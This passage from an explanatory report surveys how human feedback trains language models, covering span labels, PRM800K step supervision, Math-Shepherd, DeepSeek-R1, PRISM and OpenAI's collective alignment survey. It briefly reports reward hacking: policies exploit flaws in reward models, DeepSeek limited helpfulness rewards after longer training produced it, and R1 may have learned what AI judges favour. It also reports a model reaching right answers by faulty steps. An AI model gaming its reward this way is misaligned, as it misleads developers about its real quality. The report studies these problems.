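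The low score for token labels shows that finer labels can also make results worse. When GPT-4o judged tokens individually, it labeled about 70% of them, including many function words such as "the" and "of", which are neither good nor bad on their own. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right spans matters more than labeling as much text as possible.

The written reasoning was important in the other tests. On four programming benchmarks, the policy trained on spans solved 66.1% of problems on average when GPT-4o had reasoned before marking the spans, and 59.2% when it hadn't. A policy trained on one score per answer solved 62.5%, so training on the lower-quality spans was worse than training without spans.

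Wang and colleagues also asked people to check their reward model's critiques and spans, and they approved 94% for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for general questions. But on the general questions, the reward model had found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. So people can accept one set of marks as correct even when it differs greatly from another reasonable set. This supports CH-Wang and colleagues' view that low overlap between annotators doesn't necessarily mean they disagree.

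Researchers now also use human marks to train AI models to mark text themselves. *SOPO* (2026) and *HARPO* (2026) both train models to find hallucinations, claims that the source documents don't support, and both use RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked such claims. *SOPO* rewards the model for overlap with the human-marked spans. It measures overlap with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's marked text that people also marked) and recall (the share of the human-marked text that the model also marked). *HARPO* evaluates its reward model with character-level F1.

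With this measure, the score again depends on where the marked span starts and ends. If a person marks only "1991" and a model marks "in November 1991", the model has found the error, but only 4 of the 16 characters it marked match the person's. Precision is 0.25, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4. If whole sentences were scored instead, the same mark would be correct.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use rewriting in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They give a model written criticism of its first attempt, let it try again, and then train it to produce the second attempt without seeing the criticism. As in the experiment with Llama, the better answer comes from the model itself, so it should be within the model's abilities.

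*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) has an editor replace the faulty span in a model's reasoning and trains the model on the replacement. It notes that the original and replacement spans also form a preference pair. Both follow the same text, so DPO could compare the two spans instead of two whole answers. This would teach the model to avoid the original mistake as well as to produce the correction, but the paper leaves a systematic comparison of the two methods to future work.

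## Labelling each step of a solution: PRM800K

Annotators can judge a worked solution to a mathematical problem one step at a time, whereas in prose they have to decide where each fault begins and ends. But a program can usually check the final answer to a mathematical problem with very little computation, so detailed human feedback has to offer something that this check doesn't. OpenAI tested whether it does with PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps.

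### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, show how a language model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then made the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12.

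Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so it would accept this solution. Process supervision gives feedback on every step and would reject the second step.

Developers can train a reward model on either kind of feedback. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines an outcome reward model as one that takes a problem and a complete solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. It defines a process reward model as one that takes the problem, the steps so far and the next step, and estimates the probability that the next step is correct.

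Step labels show where the error is, as marked spans do in prose. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so labelling another whole solution "wrong" adds little information. If the first error in a ten-step solution is equally likely to be in any of the steps, identifying the step adds log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits.

### How OpenAI collected the labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used MATH, a collection of competition problems. A model based on GPT-4, which had not been through RLHF, wrote solutions with one step per line. Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

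- **Positive:** the step is correct and reasonable, and it makes progress toward the solution.
- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but it makes no progress.
- **Negative:** the step is anything else, such as a wrong calculation or an unreasonable idea.

In practice, annotators also used "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. This let the researchers decide later how to count them. Annotators could see the correct final answer but not a full reference solution. Seeing a full solution might have biased them toward one method.

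At first, annotators judged several alternative versions of each step. This was slow and repetitive, and it produced only about 5% of the data. For the rest, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first step they labelled negative. Stopping there saves work and simplifies the comparison with outcome supervision. Both kinds of feedback show that every step of a correct solution is right, so process supervision adds only the position of the first mistake in a wrong one.

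Before joining this main phase, annotators labeled 30 test questions and had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. OpenAI mixed more test questions into the later work and removed annotators whose quality dropped too low. The full release has 1,085,590 labels. Excluding the test questions and unfinished tasks leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or almost 11 labels per solution.

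### Selecting convincing wrong solutions

Labeling solutions with obvious errors wastes annotators' time, because the reward model can already recognize those errors. OpenAI therefore collected the labels in ten rounds. In each round, its current best process reward model scored a fresh batch of solutions, and annotators received the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. Because of this selection, only 14% of the labeled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73% of the labeled steps are correct.

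Lightman and colleagues estimated the value of this selection in a simulation, because collecting a second human dataset without it would have cost too much. Their large process reward model stood in for human annotators and labeled solutions to train much smaller models. Of the selected solutions, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the remaining solutions, whether right or wrong. Selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient, so 10,000 selected solutions would be worth about 26,000 random ones.

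This figure may not apply exactly to PRM800K, because the researchers retrained the model that selected solutions between rounds of the real collection but kept it fixed in the simulation. When they tried retraining it in the simulation, training became unstable and the results were no better.

### From step scores to a solution score

To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them:

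solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that step i is correct, with neutral steps counted as correct. The product estimates the probability that the solution contains no error.

One of the problems in the dataset asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Suppose a process reward model scores a correct and an incorrect solution as follows:

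| Step | Correct solution | Score | Incorrect solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.99 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.99 |
| 2 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.98 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.98 |
| 3 | So 5x = 6x − 14. | 0.97 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.10 |
| 4 | So x = 14. | 0.98 | So x = 7. | 0.90 |
| Product | | 0.92 | | 0.09 |

The incorrect solution fails to double the 7 in the third step. Its other three steps score well, and the average of all four is 0.74, but the product is only 0.09. The low product is appropriate because one error is enough to make a solution incorrect.

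Multiplying the step scores creates a small bias against long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a ten-step solution gets 0.82 and a twenty-step solution gets 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this bias, but solved slightly fewer test problems (77.6% against 78.2%).

### The best of 1,860 solutions

For the main test, OpenAI's model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems kept out of training. Each method picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. Majority vote picks the answer that occurs most often.

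| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

Choosing solutions with the process reward model gave correct answers to 29 more problems than choosing with the outcome reward model, and the gap grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, accuracy was 72.9% with the process reward model, 63.8% with the outcome reward model and 61.3% with majority vote.

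However, the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The outcome reward model used 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as in PRM800K, while the process reward model used carefully selected ones. Lightman and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training small models on the same solutions and varying only the labels, again with the large process reward model as the annotator. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data.

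Two kinds of outcome labels did worse than step labels. One came from checking final answers, and the other marked a solution correct only if every step passed the large model's check. The stricter labels worked better, so part of the problem with checking answers is that it rewards solutions like the one about face masks. Step labels still beat the stricter labels, which suggests that knowing where the error is also helps.

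The fairer comparison used no new human labels, and a model probably applies its standard more consistently than a group of people does. The large model also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that both bags end up as they began. The process reward model missed the error in a solution that gave 1/6 instead of 1/3 because it didn't account for Bob having two balls of the color Alice gave him.

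### Why an earlier study found similar accuracy

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had compared the two kinds of feedback six months earlier on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often annotators found a faulty step. Some of their policies learned by imitating human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because it teaches every step. Others learned by trial and error, with only the final answer checked. For each problem, they sampled 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

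| How the policy learned | How they chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The policies gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but those trained on answer checks reached correct answers through faulty reasoning far more often. This difference comes from how the policies were trained. With the same policy, the outcome and process reward models led to faulty reasoning rates of 4.4% and 3.5%, a small gap compared with the disagreement between annotators.

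The two reward models performed alike partly because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched 85% of the human step labels but only 77% of the answer-based labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where incorrect steps rarely lead to a correct answer.

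Lightman and colleagues explain the difference between DeepMind's result and OpenAI's by the amount of data. DeepMind's process reward model had only 9,856 step labels, about one-eightieth of the number in PRM800K, so it started as a copy of the outcome reward model. DeepMind's outcome reward model learned from 96 solutions to each problem. In OpenAI's simulation, step labels gave higher accuracy than outcome labels whenever both covered the same number of solutions, but a small number of step labels gave about the same accuracy as a large number of outcome labels. MATH problems are also harder, so knowing that a solution is wrong gives less information about where the error is.

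OpenAI didn't measure faulty reasoning, so the findings about it don't conflict. A selected solution counted as a success if its final answer was right, regardless of its steps.

Measuring faulty reasoning is also difficult. DeepMind's annotators agreed on the first wrong step in 92% of the training solutions that two people labeled, with a kappa of 0.915. This slightly overstates their agreement, since the researchers had used the same solutions to remove unreliable annotators. On solutions with correct answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether there was any error, but kappa was only 0.34, because most of these solutions had no error and annotators would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Annotators are therefore least consistent on the errors that checking the final answer can't detect, which can be subtler than the fairly clear mistakes that usually lead to a wrong answer.

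### Step labels without annotators

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with a program. A language model writes several completions from each step of a solution, and the program counts how many reach the known answer. If none do, the step is probably wrong. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which uses random samples to estimate a probability. This method produced four times as much data as PRM800K, and reward models trained on that data were better at choosing among open models' solutions to MATH problems than those trained on PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to the amount of data and to PRM800K covering only solutions from GPT-4, whose mistakes differ from those of weaker models.

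But the method measures whether a model is likely to succeed from a given point, not whether the last step was correct. Suppose each completion has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that all eight completions fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the program will label the step wrong 43% of the time, whether it is a correct step in a very hard problem or a faulty step from which the model sometimes recovers.

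In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba compared automatic and human labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. They tested how well each resulting model chose among eight solutions and found the first error in a solution. The error-finding score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of faulty solutions in which the model located the first error and the percentage of correct solutions it accepted.

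| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best of eight | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Training on human labels clearly gave the best error detection, with the least data. It also remained effective on harder problems than those the annotators had seen. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the model trained on Zhang and colleagues' completions rejected 46% of the correct solutions, compared with 14% for the model trained on PRM800K. We would expect this if labelling by completions often marks correct steps in hard problems as wrong.

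The order is different when the task is choosing among eight solutions, but all four scores are close, and none beats a majority vote (66.2). Zhang and colleagues explain that this test only checks final answers, so a reward model loses points when it correctly rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. They recommend also testing how well process reward models find errors, which OpenAI had not done systematically.

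They then combined the two automatic methods, keeping only solutions for which both methods placed the error at the same step. The 7-billion-parameter reward model they trained this way and released scored 73.5 for finding errors, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on human labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training on step labels, scored 87.9. Human labels had been better than simple automatic ones, but by early 2025 they were no longer the best way to find errors in mathematics.

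Methods that need less computation can be much less accurate. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) derives step scores from a model trained only on outcomes, using about 1/38 of the computation *Math-Shepherd* needs. Two reward models that use this approach scored only about 31 in Zhang and colleagues' test.

### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that had learned mostly from automatic checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not using a process reward model. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a policy will learn to exploit a reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation. DeepSeek adds that its failed attempts don't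 prove the approach can't work.

For mathematics, the reward instead came from a program that checked the final answer, plus a reward for putting the reasoning in the required format. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training compared each solution's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so correct solutions have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the correct solutions more likely as a whole, including any faulty steps in them. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Step rewards could help, because some failed attempts contain more correct steps than others.

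DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only with this coarse feedback, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students. On the 500 MATH problems from OpenAI's experiment, it solved 95.9% with a single attempt at each, while OpenAI's method solved 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 attempts at each. These results show that a developer can reach very high accuracy without step labels. They don't show that answer checks are better than step labels, because DeepSeek started from a newer base model.

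The reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. An answer check alone does not reward readability, so for the final R1 model DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result.

DeepSeek also needed other feedback for requests that no program can check. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs, with an earlier DeepSeek model as the judge, and used such rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps of the final stage, because longer training led to reward hacking. The final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1 to 87.6, while AIME rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. (The judge used a prompt format from Arena-Hard, so part of the gain on chat tests may come from learning what AI judges like.)

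### When human step labels are worth paying for

Researchers still used step-level feedback in 2026, but with fewer people involved. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process reward models as central to choosing among a model's answers and to working out which steps deserve credit. Its method rewards a model for correctly judging whether a whole solution is right, which also makes the model better at checking individual steps. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, insert an error into a verified logical argument and recompute everything after it, so they know exactly where the first error is. Brbic (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, uses neither human step labels nor known answers and reports results comparable to those of supervised models.

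These methods make step labels easier to obtain, but they don't remove DeepSeek's third problem. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can still exploit flaws in a process reward model without reasoning any better. Checking steps against known data instead of scoring them with a learned model can limit this, but only where the data exist. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program can extract each claim and compare it with the data.

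Human step labels are hard to justify today if a program can check the answer and only the answer matters. They are more valuable when someone will rely on the reasoning. In education, for example, Uesato and colleagues note that a wrong explanation can confuse a student even if the answer is right. Detecting such errors takes skill, and only 21 of their 91 candidate annotators passed the qualification test. A developer could reduce the cost by having people test automatic labels instead of labeling the whole training set.

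For open-ended tasks, checking the final answer is no longer an easy substitute for human labels. According to *P2S* (2026), researchers working on general questions either train another model as a judge or use the policy's own signals, such as the probability it assigns to a reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that a learned judge can add detail to a target but doesn't change where the target comes from. If there is no reference answer or description of what a good answer requires, people still have to provide one.

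PRM800K doesn't show how well people could judge a legal argument or a business plan one step at a time. Its annotators knew the correct final answer, and DeepMind's annotators had a complete reference solution. Someone judging an argument or a plan would usually have neither, and would first have to decide what counts as a step.

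## Asking people from many countries: PRISM

Two careful people can disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion or religion without either being mistaken, so preference data on such topics depend on who the annotators are. Early projects relied on small or narrow groups. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. In an early Anthropic project, 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. DeepMind recruited more widely for Sparrow, but all 533 annotators who reported their background lived in the United Kingdom.

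In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected these figures to compare earlier projects with their own. They also note that existing datasets include little information about who made each judgment, so other researchers can't check whether a preference is widespread or belongs to one group. PRISM links every judgment to a detailed profile of the person who made it. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

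### From a survey to a conversation

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The task took about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour. Total pay came to about £15,000, or 22 pence per rating.

Participants began with a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They largely agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

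Participants then held up to about six conversations, ideally two of each of three types. In "unguided" conversations they could discuss anything. In "values guided" ones they chose a subject important to them, such as work, religion or family. In "controversy guided" ones they chose a subject that people in their community or country would disagree about. Up to four randomly chosen models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers at a time. This produced 68,371 ratings, about 49 for each person who reached this stage.

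PRISM has no guidelines on what makes an answer good, whereas NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference specified how serious different flaws were. Such instructions make judgments more consistent, but they would have hidden some of the disagreement that PRISM was meant to record.

After each conversation, participants rated how well their chosen model had done on qualities such as safety and creativity, and how much each quality had influenced their choice. These ratings correlated only weakly with their survey answers. Someone who cares about safety in general may never have a conversation in which it matters, or may care more about another quality when reading real responses. A survey of what people want from AI is therefore a poor substitute for their judgments of actual responses.

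Prolific supplied samples of 386 people in the US and 341 in the UK, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The match was imperfect, and when the researchers tried to correct it, they found no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add to the US sample. They also ran separate studies for other countries so that those with the most Prolific workers would not dominate.

### A slider without numbers

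Participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because they show how much better one answer is than another. Researchers can also convert ratings into rankings later, but not the reverse.

A slider is harder to use consistently than a choice between two answers. Scores bunched at the slider's two ends (1 and 100) and at its starting position (50). When two models gave the same person identical answers, the two scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median difference of 1. PRISM recommends treating gaps smaller than 5 to 10 points as ties.

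Comparing scores between people is harder. Eight participants wrote "hello" and received the same greeting with an offer of help. Their scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. People are unlikely to disagree deeply about a greeting, so much of this spread probably comes from differences in how they use the slider.

Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average score and dividing by their standard deviation. But if one person usually gives scores around 70 and another around 15, the second may be a harsh judge, or the models may serve that person badly. The correction would remove the difference in both cases, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. In practice, raw and corrected scores put the 21 models in nearly the same order.

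Comparisons avoid this problem, as Thurstone intended. Kirk and colleagues write that, in hindsight, it might have been better to ask for rankings, alone or with ratings.

### Who raises which topics?

The dataset can show whether people from different backgrounds use language models differently. In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues used a program to group the opening messages by meaning. About 70% fell into 22 topics, and the rest fit none.

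The topics people raised varied with their gender, age and birthplace. Women wrote 168 of the 286 messages about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or 59%, although they made up 48% of participants. Older people asked more about elections and travel. People born in the US asked about abortion more often than those from almost any other region.

The researchers ran a regression for each topic to separate the effects of age, gender, birth region, ethnicity and religion, controlling for the type of conversation. Of 638 estimated differences between groups, 73 were statistically significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance. But the regressions explained only 3% of the variation in topic choice on average, and 11% at most, so a person's background is a weak predictor of what they will ask about.

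People from different groups also asked many of the same questions. Of the small clusters of nearly identical messages, 84% were at least as mixed as random sampling would make them. One cluster, on whether God exists, had messages from seven religious and seven nonreligious participants. Three people who asked this question received the one-word answer "yes" and gave it scores of 71, 17 and 17.

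### How rankings change with who is asked

The second case study ranks the 21 models according to different groups. Kirk and colleagues converted the scores into pairwise comparisons, counting gaps of up to five points as ties, and combined them using Pairwise Rank Centrality. This method works like a long series of challenges, starting with any model. At each step, a randomly chosen challenger replaces the current model with a probability equal to the challenger's win rate against it. A model's score is the share of time it spends as the current model in the long run. With only two models, one that wins 60% of comparisons would score 0.6.

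Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants from the US. The smallest Llama 2 model dropped seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa.

These shifts may not reflect regional tastes. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, almost any of the ten best models could rank first. PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, so chance alone could move a model several places in either group's ranking.

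How well a model did also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and worse in unguided conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Kirk and colleagues also compared PRISM with the public website Arena, using 14 models that appear in both. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and Zephyr did significantly better. Arena's users ask more about code and other practical tasks, so this difference could come from the questions as well as the people.

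Some of it may also come from style. Scores were 2.7 points higher for an extra 100 characters, 7.2 points higher for responses with a numbered or bulleted list, and 9 points lower for responses that refused to engage with the question. But all the tested features together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

### How the choice of sample changes who is served well

A developer usually has to release one model to everyone, so in the third case study Kirk and colleagues examined who benefits when a particular group chooses it. They drew a sample of participants and found the model that sample rated highest on average. They then calculated how highly a wider population, or one group within it, rated the chosen model. They repeated this many times for samples of different sizes and compositions.

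Small samples tended to choose models that were worse for the population as a whole. Samples of 100 men also tended to choose worse models than samples of 100 people drawn from the full US sample. More surprisingly, samples of 100 white people tended to choose models that the US population rated higher than those chosen by representative samples of 100, but non-white participants were worse off.

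An example with invented ratings shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two models, and 70% of the population is white:

| | White people | Non-white people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 72 | 55 | 66.9 |
| Model Y | 66 | 65 | 65.7 |

The last column is a weighted average. For X, it is 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 55 = 66.9. X is slightly better for the population as a whole, but much worse for non-white people.

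Now suppose the difference between one person's ratings of X and Y has a standard deviation of 30. In a sample of 100, the average difference then has a standard error of 30 / √100 = 3. Among white people, the true difference is 6 points in favor of X, which is two standard errors, so X gets the higher average rating in about 98% of white samples. In the whole population, the difference is only 1.2 points, or 0.4 standard errors, so X gets the higher average rating in about 66% of representative samples.

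The expected rating for non-white people is therefore 0.98 × 55 + 0.02 × 65 = 55.2 when a white sample chooses, and 0.66 × 55 + 0.34 × 65 = 58.4 when a representative sample does:

| Who chooses | Chance of choosing X | Expected rating, everyone | Expected rating, non-white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 white people | 98% | 66.9 | 55.2 |
| 100 representative people | 66% | 66.5 | 58.4 |

Kirk and colleagues compare whole distributions rather than averages, using first-order stochastic dominance. By this standard, one way of sampling is better than another if, for every level of satisfaction, it is at least as likely to reach that level or higher. In the example, the white sample is better for the population as a whole because it is more likely to produce 66.9 rather than 65.7, but worse for non-white people because it is more likely to produce 55 rather than 65.

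The example also shows a limit of representative sampling. The representative sample helps non-white people here only because it is so small that Y wins through sampling error a third of the time. With a representative sample of 10,000, X would win almost every time. Including a minority in the sample doesn't protect that minority if the developer then picks the option with the highest average, so the outcome depends heavily on how the developer combines conflicting judgments.

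No single choice satisfied most people. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others, compared with 25% for a model chosen at random from four.

The UK sample gave similar results. But Kirk and colleagues selected among existing models, whereas a developer would train new ones on each group's feedback. They also warn that their samples are too small to be representative in ways they didn't measure. And a group may favor a different model because its members ask about different things, not because they have different tastes.

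### Do demographics predict a person's judgments?

PRISM provides good evidence that people want different things from a model. It is less clear whether someone's age, gender or ethnicity tells us what they want. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on five existing datasets in which people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, with about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people in total.

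The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict each annotator's rating, using the same kind of architecture as a reward model. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number that linked all of their ratings, or both.

When the texts were new but the annotators were familiar, demographics improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers brought no further gain. When the annotators were new as well, neither was much better than the text alone. An ID number means nothing for a person the model hasn't seen, but demographics should still have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge politeness.

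Annotators' characteristics helped with familiar annotators mostly because the model had learned to recognize individuals. Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data with people whose combination was common, and found that the gains were concentrated in the first group. If a dataset contains only one Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree, that description identifies him as surely as an ID number does.

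The models that used ID numbers also came closest to predicting the spread of ratings on the texts that divided annotators most.

These results are evidence against using a demographic profile to guess what a person wants, but they don't show that demographic groups are alike. All the annotators lived in the US, so the study can't be used to compare countries, which is PRISM's main subject. The annotators also rated tweets, emails and similar texts more often than chatbot conversations. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting result from Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who found that demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

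Still, a developer who wants to predict individual preferences probably gains more from several judgments by the same person than from a longer questionnaire. PRISM has both, with about as many ratings per person as these five datasets have on average. Recruiting from many groups remains useful because it makes the data more likely to include people with unusual preferences, even if background doesn't reveal which people have them.

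### Who is still missing

PRISM is more varied than the early datasets but far from representative of the world's population. About 65% of participants are white, and 59% have at least a bachelor's degree. More than 40% were born in the US or the UK. Only 17 people were born in India, China, Indonesia or Brazil, and 23 countries have only one participant each.

The recruitment method explains much of this. Kirk and colleagues accepted only people fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English. They also looked for people who still lived in their country of birth. All 6,584 Prolific workers in Africa who met these conditions lived in South Africa. Regional labels can therefore mislead. For example, 94% of the participants from the Middle East were born in Israel, and they took part within weeks of the start of the war in Gaza.

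The answers were also short. The researchers told the models to write no more than about 50 words, so that length wouldn't sway people and reading wouldn't tire them. The models often went over this limit, writing 89 words on average, but that is still too short for the ratings to show how people would judge a long report or essay.

Even a wider range of people can only reveal preferences between the answers they are shown. All the models in PRISM date from 2023 or earlier, and many had already been trained toward certain cultural norms. The paper introducing Community Alignment, a later dataset, found that PRISM's candidate answers were too alike.

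### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used judgments from people in many countries to revise the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company had earlier run pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

For the 2025 survey, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt, which avoids the problem of comparing slider scores. A model wrote three of the answers to reflect different views of how best to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

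OpenAI gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, and had it rank the same answers according to the rules. The participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure depends on how the model applies the rules, which leave room for interpretation. OpenAI also notes that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences. The model may therefore have ranked answers as people would, even where the rules were unclear or implied a different ranking. That would make the rules look closer to public opinion than they are.

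OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. After an internal review, the company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

This gives the public influence, but OpenAI kept control. It chose the prompts, made the final decisions, and didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they meant. Still, there is a case against following the rankings automatically, because someone judging a single political message has no reason to consider what would happen if a model wrote millions of them.

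The survey focused on preferences that many participants shared and left their disagreements for later work. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released more detailed data from the same survey in *CoVal* (January 2026). Besides ranking answers, participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

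The criteria show why people disagree, whereas a ranking would show only that they preferred different answers. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires the relevant Islamic context, while another requires the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it.

Hitzig and colleagues score an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a participant added and rated 10 and that nobody else rated. A different weighting would give individual participants more or less influence, and the researchers don't present theirs as the best.

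They tested the scores with 982 people, including 297 new participants, on newly written answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. A single set of criteria can therefore describe the group's average preference fairly well but predict an individual's preferences less reliably.

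## Offering people answers that differ: Community Alignment

Recruiting people from many countries, as PRISM did, reveals little if all the answers they can choose from express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model offers four secular replies, a devout annotator can only pick the best of them, and the dataset will contain nothing about faith.

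Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how often models leave out such alternatives and how much this limits training. They then built Community Alignment, a dataset whose candidate answers differ by design.

### Two dimensions of values

To compare people with models, the researchers described the values in an answer using two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey.

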